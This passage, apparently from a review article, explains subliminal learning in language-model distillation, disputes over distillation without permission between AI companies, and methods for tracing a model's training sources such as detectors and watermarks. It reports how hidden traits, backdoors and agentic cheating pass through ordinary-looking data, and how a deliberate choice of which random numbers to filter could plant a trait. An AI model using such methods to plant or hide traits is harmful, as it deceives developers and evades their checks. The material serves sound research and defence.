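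In this set-up, the first step goes along Fv instead of v, where F is the average of JᵀΛJ and Λ accounts for how the model turns scores into probabilities. The inner product of Fv with v still can't be negative, but F stretches some directions and shrinks others. Further training gradually corrects this distortion, but when the student learns from sampled numbers, it also magnifies the sampling noise in the directions that F shrank. More samples reduce the noise, and Chen and colleagues found that new answers to old prompts helped as much as new prompts. A developer who distils with soft targets may therefore pass on a hidden trait with much less data.

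Two other assumptions fail in most language-model experiments. When the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt, the teacher has the same weights as the student, so v is zero and the theorem doesn't apply unless the prompt can be treated as a change to the model. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the change to each weight separately and could make the inner product negative. Yet *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that language models picked up the trait with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. Under plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the weak signal, and Adam's rescaling limited their effect.

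The proof assumes that teacher and student share starting weights, but transfer may not require this in practice. According to the review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), Cloud's group saw no transfer when teacher and student came from different original models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between small models that differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data. It also reports transfer between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, in both directions, and between larger models pretrained on different text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

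### Which tokens carry the trait

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how the effect works in language models, two of which concern the training data. Zur and colleagues proposed one of these, called token entanglement. A model has many more tokens than internal dimensions, so the directions that represent different tokens must overlap. Training that makes "087" more likely might therefore also make "owl" more likely.

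*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this idea with an experiment in which the teacher had a favourite number. The researchers replaced the student's output direction for that number with others chosen for how much they overlapped with similar tokens. The preference did not appear when there was no overlap, and the effect generally grew with the overlap. This is a favourable case for the theory because 36 of the 40 tokens closest to the favourite number were also numbers, and there is less reason to expect overlap between owls and numbers.

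Schrodi and colleagues found that traits can transfer without entanglement. According to Blank and colleagues' summary of the work, transfer persisted when students trained only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait. Schrodi's group traced the signal to a small number of "divergence tokens", the points in the text where teachers with different traits would produce different next tokens. When they left these tokens out of the training loss, the trait no longer transferred.

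*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) adds that researchers use "entanglement" to mean at least four things: an animal and a number vary together in a model's answers, the two have similar output directions, the animal can be read from the model's internal state, or that state controls the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

An experiment without a teacher suggests that the signal can also be spread across many numbers. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note from November 2026, Long and Paulo used random numbers from a computer program as training data. They estimated how each number would affect a small Llama model's tendency to name the elephant in its answers. They then trained a new copy on the same lists but excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers estimated to reduce that tendency most. The share of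 answers naming the elephant rose from 17% to 80%. Excluding a random 27% had almost no effect.

Long and Paulo also sorted the numbers into ten groups by estimated effect and excluded one group at a time. The liking for elephants changed steadily from group to group, so the effect did not come from a few special numbers. This does not necessarily contradict the work on divergence tokens, because random numbers don't divide into tokens that every teacher would write and tokens that differ between teachers. A teacher's text does, and only the second kind can give information about the teacher's trait.

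### What changes inside the student

The other two explanations concern the student. Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They measured the average shift that a system prompt such as "You love cats" caused in the teacher, and the average shift that training caused in the student. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, but the shift in a student trained on ordinary number lists had little similarity to the teacher's.

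They then intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the trait hardly passed on, even though the system prompt was still there. When they undid the change along the student's own vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. Adding the vector to an untrained model was also enough to produce the trait. The vector therefore accounts for most of the effect, though perhaps not all of what happens in the student.

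This explanation also predicted which traits would pass on. Among 16 animals, a preference usually transferred well if the animal's vector strongly affected the original Qwen model. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not learn to prefer those animals. The explanation also helps explain why transfer between different models is weak. Adding the OLMo model's vector for a trait to that model made it worse at predicting the number lists of a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

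Liu and colleagues describe how such a change builds up during training. They score each list by how much more probable it is under the trait prompt than under neutral prompts, on a log scale. They prove that the average score can't be negative for lists the teacher wrote with the trait, by the same arithmetic as in the example with odd numbers. A list's score correlated only weakly with the effect of training on that list once (0.05 to 0.27). After 200 steps, students trained on groups of lists with higher scores had moved further towards the trait, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. These later correlations are higher partly because they compare group averages, which are less noisy than single lists. Their account is compatible with the steering-vector explanation, and concerns the path that training takes rather than the end result.

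Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about whether students trained on data from a teacher with a system prompt change in a way that resembles a steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found such changes only in students whose teachers had a steering vector. One reason may be that the two groups compared the changes with different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured the shift caused by the teacher's actual prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on the data from prompted teachers. The two groups used different models, and nobody has yet explained the discrepancy.

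Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between owls and numbers comes from meaning, as it would if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The links are therefore at least partly accidents of a particular model's weights, as in the digit experiment.

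### Transfer between related traits

A teacher's data can make a student more likely to name items related to the teacher's favourite, which one might not expect if the links are accidental. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, cities or animals, and measured how much each student's probability of naming every item in the same category changed. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

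Across 900 cases of subliminal learning, the teacher's own trait gained the most out of 30 candidates in 24.7%, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance. Some other trait gained more in the remaining 75.3%. In 56.4% of cases, a trait from the same group as the teacher's, such as another green, gained more than the teacher's own.

Under the theorem's approximation, related traits can pass together even when the links are accidental. The teacher's output changes by Jv, so similar changes v produce similar changes in output, even though J may be an accident of training. A student that learns from "emerald" numbers therefore moves in much the same direction as one that learns from "green" numbers.

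Zhao and Zhong also tested how well each explanation predicted the full pattern of transfer among the 30 traits. In 12 settings with one Qwen model, the effect of adding the teacher's prompt vector to the student correlated with this pattern at between 0.35 and 0.81. Two measures based on token entanglement correlated much less strongly, at between −0.13 and 0.44. These results and the interventions by Blank and colleagues are the best evidence for the steering-vector explanation over entanglement, though they all come from fairly small models that share a starting point with their teachers.

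### Reproductions and failures

The effect is real but erratic. In the study by van der Weijden and colleagues, it was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Even in Qwen, students trained on numbers from a teacher that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers did. The researchers expected single-digit numbers to produce a weaker effect than three-digit ones, because single digits leave the teacher fewer choices, but the effect was stronger.

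Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that much depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher, starting from a model that named the wolf 8.9% of the time:

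| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The best rank differed from animal to animal, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning in language models only when they used LoRA. Not every network needs LoRA for the effect, since it also appeared in the digit experiment, where all the weights were trained. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the original GPT results depended on LoRA.

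The system prompt also affects how strongly the trait passes to the student. At rank 32, the wolf student named the wolf in only 12.9% of answers when the researchers removed the default prompt it had trained with. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt, for both training and testing, raised the best result to 75.8%.

Teams have reached opposite results with the same model family. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe searched for good training settings and got Llama 3.1 students that named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time.

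Hu and colleagues offer a partial explanation: the trait may be in the data even when a student fails to learn it. They searched for the system prompt that made the original model best at predicting a given set of number lists. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they found named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also recovered traits from data that had not changed the student at all. When they altered the training, for instance by adjusting only the part of the model that turns tokens into internal activity, some models that had seemed immune acquired the trait. So if one training recipe fails to reproduce the effect, the data may still contain the trait.

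Researchers have extended the effect beyond preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that teacher models also passed on better letter counting, a tendency to cheat while working as an agent, and a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger). The paper presents these results as proof that such transfer is possible and notes that it is sensitive to the exact set-up.

### What prevention achieves and costs

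Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, developed a method called liminal training, which penalizes the student whenever its predictions differ from the original model's. The penalty is strongest in the first pass over the data and then fades to zero. They tested the method on number lists and on worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the student is supposed to learn something useful.

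| Training | Animal, number lists | Animal, worked solutions | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, teacher without the trait | 0.0 | −0.2 | +25.2 |
| Ordinary, teacher with the trait | +3.0 | +3.3 | +23.0 |
| Liminal, teacher with the trait | +0.2 | +0.9 | +22.2 |

*Average change in percentage points across five models. "Animal" is the probability of naming the teacher's favourite.*

On average, liminal training removed about three quarters of the transfer through worked solutions and lowered mathematics scores by less than a point. The results varied widely between models. The Llama model scored 7.3 points lower than it did with ordinary training on the same data, and Gemma still acquired a good deal of the trait, which rose by 4.1 points instead of 13.3. The penalty worked better when applied early in training than when applied late.

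The alternatives did worse. Rewording the prompts often left the transfer intact. Freezing the model's early layers reduced it only partly, and freezing more layers made the student learn less mathematics.

Liminal training also failed in the digit experiment, where Kitkana and Arora found that it reduced the students' accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Learning slowed while the penalty was strong and sped up again as the penalty weakened, so the method delayed the transfer without removing its cause.

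Liu and colleagues penalise movement only along the direction of a known trait, and only when the movement exceeds a set limit. This reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. The student can still learn everything else, but the developer has to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) identifies the same limitation in inoculation prompting, which puts the trait's system prompt into the training examples so that the student can fit them without changing. A developer who already suspects a malicious teacher could choose another one. Traits that nobody suspects are harder to handle, and the penalty used in liminal training is more relevant to them because it is broader, though it is also less reliable.

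### What filtering by content can guarantee

A content filter can guarantee only the properties it checks. It can remove every list that mentions an owl and every answer in the wrong format, which stops a student from copying their explicit content. The student may still come to prefer owls, because the trait can depend on slight differences in how often various acceptable examples appear.

Checking that answers are correct doesn't stop a trait from passing to the student either. Yanagisawa and colleagues discarded every worked solution with a wrong final answer, but Gemma's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal still rose by 13.3 points. A teacher can word a correct solution in many ways, and its trait may affect which wording it produces.

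Filtering could even introduce a trait. In Long and Paulo's experiment, the numbers were random, and the preference for elephants came entirely from the choice of which ones to leave out. An ordinary filter is unlikely to make such a choice by accident, but someone could deliberately influence a model this way while publishing only random numbers.

Testing the finished student helps catch traits that the developer thinks to test for, under the conditions tested. Nief and colleagues trained one student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, so a developer who tested it only under the default prompt would have found nothing unusual.

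The most useful things to know are which model wrote the data, what prompt it had, and whether the student started from the same weights. Using a student unrelated to the teacher considerably lowers the risk of passing on hidden traits, but doesn't remove it, because traits have also passed between different models. A developer can take this precaution only if the data still include a record of which model produced them.

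## Distillation without permission between companies

Developers can look for a teacher's errors and hidden traits in a student only if they know which model the teacher was. DeepSeek, for example, named R1 as the teacher of its six small models. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and three US government agencies accused several Chinese developers of secretly training on American models' answers without permission. The Chinese government rejects the accusations, so the origin of some widely used models is in dispute.

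### What permission changes

Distillation uses the same technique with or without permission from the teacher model's owner. A company can distil its own large model into a cheaper one without anyone else's consent, and the owners of many open models let anyone distil them. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the disputed training broke its terms of service.

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that American intellectual-property law hardly covers distillation, so breaking a company's terms is not necessarily theft. Text without enough human authorship has no copyright, and a company can hardly call its model's answers a trade secret when it gives them to any customer. Developers who use false identities to get past a block may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but the offence would be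 the access, not the training.

Rivals in the United States distil each other's models too. Sokhansanj cites testimony from Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, in which Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method but objects to its covert, unauthorised use on an industrial scale.

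### The February accusation

Anthropic made its first public accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

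Anthropic published these counts, the skills each laboratory sought and an approximate version of a typical prompt. It said the attribution rested on evidence such as IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It did not publish the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The most specific evidence concerns MiniMax. Anthropic says it noticed that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

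Anthropic also wrote that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but gave no measurement. It has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with the laboratories and supports limits on chip exports to China. If Chinese developers had made the same progress unaided, those limits would look less effective.

### The government advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

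The advisory identifies the teacher models in more detail than Anthropic's statement does. It lists twelve for DeepSeek and says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The entries for these two companies contain no exchange counts, logs or test results.

The dates in the DeepSeek entry are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek used the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions.

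The NSA, CISA and FBI conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. A large campaign is good evidence that a company valued the data, but it doesn't show how much the data improved its models.

### Anthropic's September figures

Two days later, Anthropic published larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five.

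| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

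*The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the activity lasted all three months.*

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The totals also overlap with older ones. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, uses an earlier Anthropic figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. Adding that to the 151 million would count some exchanges twice.

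Some of these exchanges had purposes other than supplying answers for a student model to copy. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. Laboratories also had Claude grade other models' answers, write practice tasks and help with their research. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work, with Moonshot passing on almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

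The September report has more dates and numbers than the February statement, but still no logs. Anthropic listed the internet domains and app names of a network of fake dating apps, which outsiders can look up, but published no such list for the distillation campaigns. The report also gives no data to support Anthropic's statements that its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected, and that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models trained on its outputs without permission.

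It also doesn't confirm the advisory's claim about Kimi K3. Anthropic says that most of the customer requests Moonshot relayed in those ten days went to Opus, a less capable line of models than Fable. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot may have obtained Fable's answers in some other way.

Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade-secret argument would be stronger if distillers could obtain a model's full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could. In September, Anthropic alleged that several laboratories had obtained such reasoning from Claude.

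### Defences and the 90 to 99% claim

On 12 October, Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that "early evidence" showed new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted. That figure doesn't show how many finished answers distillers still collect, and it presumably leaves out any extraction that Anthropic failed to detect.

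Anthropic's defences against distillation include showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, blocking suspicious requests and setting tighter limits for accounts that keep trying. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts and given up meaningful revenue. Anthropic put the rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1%.

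许 also reports a test of how much the full reasoning helps a distiller. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software. A student trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%, so hiding the full reasoning lowered the score by 8.6 percentage points. The article gives no score from before the training, so the test doesn't show how much of the 71.8% came from Claude.

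One company's defences may simply send distillers elsewhere. Anthropic says that after Zhipu gave up on Fable, its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. OpenAI described its defences against distillation, which include model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November.

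### The replies from China

The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded to the advisory the next day, calling on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

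Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the Commerce Ministry went further, calling the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. This defends distillation in general, but it doesn't address whether the named companies used fraudulent accounts or trained particular models on Claude's answers.

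The companies have said much less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek said earlier that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's answers, but that statement was about web pages in R1's training data, so it does not cover the later accusations.

### How much the models gained

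Large-scale unlicensed distillation probably took place, since OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. The agencies' advisory is some further evidence, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data. Much less is known about how far distillation explains the strength of the Chinese models. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Sokhansanj doubts that distillation contributed so much. He points out that Anthropic's February statement attributed by far the fewest exchanges to DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest.

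The number of exchanges is weak evidence for either side. The student model that Ren and colleagues trained on only about 20,000 solutions improved greatly at mathematics, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could matter a lot, particularly to a model that had not yet learned to reason at length. A company could also collect 100 million exchanges and gain little if most of them covered what its model could already do. The counts don't show how long the answers were, how many the developers kept or which models they trained on them.

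DeepSeek's total number of exchanges has also grown since Sokhansanj wrote. Anthropic reported about 80 times as many for two weeks in July as in its February statement. But those later exchanges can't explain the models DeepSeek had already released, and neither figure includes answers from other companies' models.

The timing suggests that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese models caught up. By SCSP's approximate figures, from an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese model was 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the catching up came before or soon after the start of the campaigns the agencies describe, and the gap then widened while those campaigns continued. It might have widened more without them, and earlier distillation may have gone unreported. SCSP warns that the narrowing alone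 isn't enough to tell how much of the gain came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

Scores for individual models are just as hard to interpret. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to its alleged teacher, on four programming tests. K3 scored slightly higher on one, 68.5% against 67.4%, and far lower on another, 21.5% against 55.8%. K3 could show this pattern whether it had copied only some of its teacher's skills or had never learned from Claude. It had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's programming without a teacher.

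A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the disputed answers and once without, but probably only the accused companies have everything this requires. Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate how much distillation improves dangerous capabilities, and whether models that anyone can download already provide the same help.

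### What an unrecorded teacher means for users

A company that distils a model without permission has a reason to hide which model it used as the teacher. If it does, its users don't know which faults to look for. Suppose a version of Claude gives the wrong dose for a drug, and Anthropic corrects the mistake in the next version. A hospital that uses a student of the older version won't know that its own model may have the same mistake. The same applies to habits and hidden traits that the student may have picked up from the teacher.

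Some errors might be deliberate. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. A student model could learn from the altered answers without its developer noticing. Ordinary customers whom the company wrongly suspects could also receive them.

The student model can also lack its teacher's safeguards, although refusals are often lost in distillation even when the teacher's owner has agreed to it. Users therefore need safety tests of the finished model, whoever its teacher was. If Anthropic's account of the relayed requests is right, even these tests can mislead, because someone who evaluated Kimi or DeepSeek through the company's own service may at times have been evaluating Claude, with its knowledge and safeguards. Those results would not apply to a downloaded copy of the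 model.

A dispute over a model's origin also extends to products built on that model. Cognition, an American company, openly says it made its programming model SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. Its customers can trace SWE-2 back to K3, but they cannot trace which models K3 learned from.

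## Finding out what a model learned from

An outsider can investigate where a model's knowledge came from by examining text the model may have trained on, questioning the model, or reading what its developer has published. The tests for this require different kinds of access.

| Question | Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did a model write this text? | Detector | The text |
| | Watermark check | The text and the secret key of the model's owner |
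| Did this model train on that model's output? | Watermark trace | The key and the ability to query the student; the student's weights make the test more sensitive |
| | Comparison of behaviour | The ability to query the student and many unrelated models |
| | Membership test | The student's weights and the exact text |
| Which documents produced this answer? | Text matching | The answer and the training data |
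| | Influence estimate | The weights and the training data |

### Whether a model wrote a text

Many detectors use a language model to compute a text's perplexity, because generated text tends to consist of words that other models also give a high probability. Others look for habits of phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions two, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly".

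Suppose a developer has 1,000 documents, half of them synthetic, and a detector that catches 95% of synthetic documents and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The developer removes 475 synthetic documents and 10 human ones. Of the 515 that remain, 25 are synthetic, or about 5%. Real detectors can miss many more. The one Visokay and colleagues used on web crawls missed just over a quarter of fully generated English texts. At that rate, about a fifth of the documents remaining in this example would be synthetic.

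A developer who only wants to know how much of a corpus is synthetic can correct for these errors. If the detector flags a share f of the documents, catches a share c of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, the synthetic share is

(f − e) / (c − e)

In the example, the detector flags 485 documents, so the estimated synthetic share is (0.485 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or one half. The correction works only if the developer knows the detector's error rates for this kind of text. If the detector flagged 5% of human documents instead of the assumed 2%, a corpus with no synthetic text would appear to be 3% synthetic.

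Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole corpus by comparing it with text from before chatbots were common. They measure how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare word sequences it contains, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's probability. The score is

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of three measurements, μ is their average in the older text, and Σ describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. A high score means the corpus differs from human text by more than the usual variation.

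They tested the method on four generators, using 12 generated and 12 human documents for each. A randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the generator. When they excluded scoring models related to the generator, the range was 82% to 96%. But the generators were small, with at most 135 million parameters each, and text from a frontier model is probably much harder to recognise.

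### Which human writing a detector removes

Detectors remove some kinds of human writing more often than others. One that relies on predictable or repetitive wording will tend to flag formulaic documents, such as contracts and clinical notes. It may also flag the work of people writing in a second language if they use mostly common words and set phrases.

Myakala and colleagues measured this for several genres. They first used only 15 documents per genre to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents, but it flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts. When they instead used 100 separate documents from the same genre, the threshold flagged between 4% and 7% in every genre. Except for source code, the test documents came from templates instead of real lawyers, doctors or journalists, so rates for real writing may differ.

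Removing too much text can also delete facts. In another test, Myakala and colleagues put eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70% synthetic, then removed parts of it, starting with the most suspicious. After they removed 60% of the corpus, a small model fine-tuned on the rest still recalled seven or eight of the facts. Removing 75% deleted two or three of the documents containing the facts, and the model recalled only five or six. The model also learned the facts well from the unfiltered corpus, so the experiment doesn't show any benefit from filtering.

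Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text could not show whether a synthetic document carries a hidden trait, because subliminal learning works through text that looks ordinary.

### Watermarks in generated text

Developers can make their models' text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. A model often has several equally suitable next words, such as "overcast" or "grey" after "The weather today was cold and", and normally picks between them using a random number. In Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the key and the previous few words determine the choice. Anyone with the key can then check whether a text follows the pattern more often than it would by chance.

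Anthropic lists several limits. The watermark is weak in short passages, in code and in factual statements, where few alternative words would work equally well. Light editing probably leaves it detectable, but a complete rewrite removes it. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and its absence doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Another company's model has a different key, so a developer filtering a web crawl this way would need a key or a checking service from every company whose models might have contributed.

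Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers to mark generated content. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Anthropic announced in August that it would include the watermark in future Claude models worldwide and add it to older models over the following months.

### How a watermark passes to a student

A student trained on watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the watermark. Researchers call such text "radioactive". Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed how the owner of a teacher model can test for this:

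1. For every pair of preceding tokens, the secret key selects a quarter of the vocabulary as "green". The teacher's program raises the scores of green tokens, so the teacher writes them more than 25% of the time.
2. The student trains on this text and learns a slight preference for the same tokens after the same pairs.
3. The teacher's owner collects the student's predictions and counts the green tokens. An unrelated student should choose them 25% of the time.

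Suppose 27% of the tokens a student produces are green. In a sample of 100 tokens, that is indistinguishable from chance, which would give about 25 green tokens and typically vary by about four. In 10,000 tokens, chance would give about 2,500 and typically vary by 43, so a count of 2,700 would happen by chance only a few times in a million. With enough text, investigators can therefore detect a trace too weak to notice in a single answer.

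Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat write 100,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on mixtures with different shares of watermarked text. They ran the test with and without access to the student's weights, and with and without a copy of the text the student had trained on. The table gives the p-value, the probability that an unrelated student would show at least as strong a preference.

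| What the teacher's owner has | With the student's weights | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
| The exact training text | Below 10⁻³⁰ when 1% is watermarked | Below 10⁻¹⁰ when 1% is watermarked |
| Only similar text | Below 10⁻⁵ when 5% is watermarked | Below 10⁻⁵ when 10% is watermarked |

Access to the weights helps because the owner can feed watermarked text through the student and examine its prediction at every position. With only queries, the owner has to wait for the student to write suitable word pairs. Sander and colleagues estimate that their query-only test would take about 10,000 queries.

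Investigators could wrongly accuse a developer if they count text that the student repeats from their prompts, because those prompts contain watermarked text. When Sander and colleagues counted these repeats in the query-only test, students that had never trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they excluded the repeats, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of an unrelated model.

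The trace can also be too weak to find. In a query-only test, the typical p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token to about 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four, although all of the student's training text was watermarked. The trace weakens because longer sequences seldom recur in that text. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened a trace, raising its p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) also reports that students lose a learned watermark when fine-tuned on normal text.

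That paper also points out that someone could train a student to produce another company's watermark and use it to write damaging text, which a watermark check would then attribute to the wrong model. A trace of the teacher in a student also doesn't show whether the developer questioned the teacher directly or unknowingly collected its replies from the web.

Watermarks do not seem to make the teacher's text less useful for training. *TextSeal* (2026) compares students that learned mathematics from a teacher's written reasoning. The student of an unwatermarked teacher scored 78.8% on GSM8K, and three students whose teachers each used a different watermark scored 77.7%, 78.8% and 81.0%. A developer who distils without permission would therefore not see a drop in the student's performance that gave the watermark away.

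### Ancestry without a watermark

Anthropic announced its watermark after the distillation campaigns it has described, which ran up to July 2026, so investigators of older cases need other evidence.

Investigators who have the student model's weights and the exact text it may have trained on can use a membership test. The test compares the student's loss on that text with its loss on similar text it can't have seen, since models usually predict their training examples unusually well. Sander and colleagues found that such a test could identify their students with a p-value of 10⁻³⁰, but only when they knew exactly what the students had trained on. In 2024, they knew of no method that worked without a watermark when investigators had only similar text.

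Another approach is to ask a suspected student many questions and measure how much its behaviour resembles the teacher's. Resemblance alone proves little, because Stanton and colleagues found that students often agreed with a teacher they had never learned from nearly as much as its own student did. Investigators therefore give the same questions to unrelated models. If M unrelated models take the test and k of them resemble the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does, the p-value is

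(1 + k) / (1 + M)

With 19 unrelated models, the p-value can't fall below 5%, even if the suspect resembles the teacher most. A p-value below 1% requires at least 100 unrelated models. The calculation also assumes that the suspect would be comparable to these models if it had not been distilled from the teacher. Suitable models are hard to find now that chatbot replies are common on the web, because a supposedly unrelated model may have learned from the teacher by accident. This would make the suspect's resemblance to the teacher look less unusual, so the test could miss real distillation.

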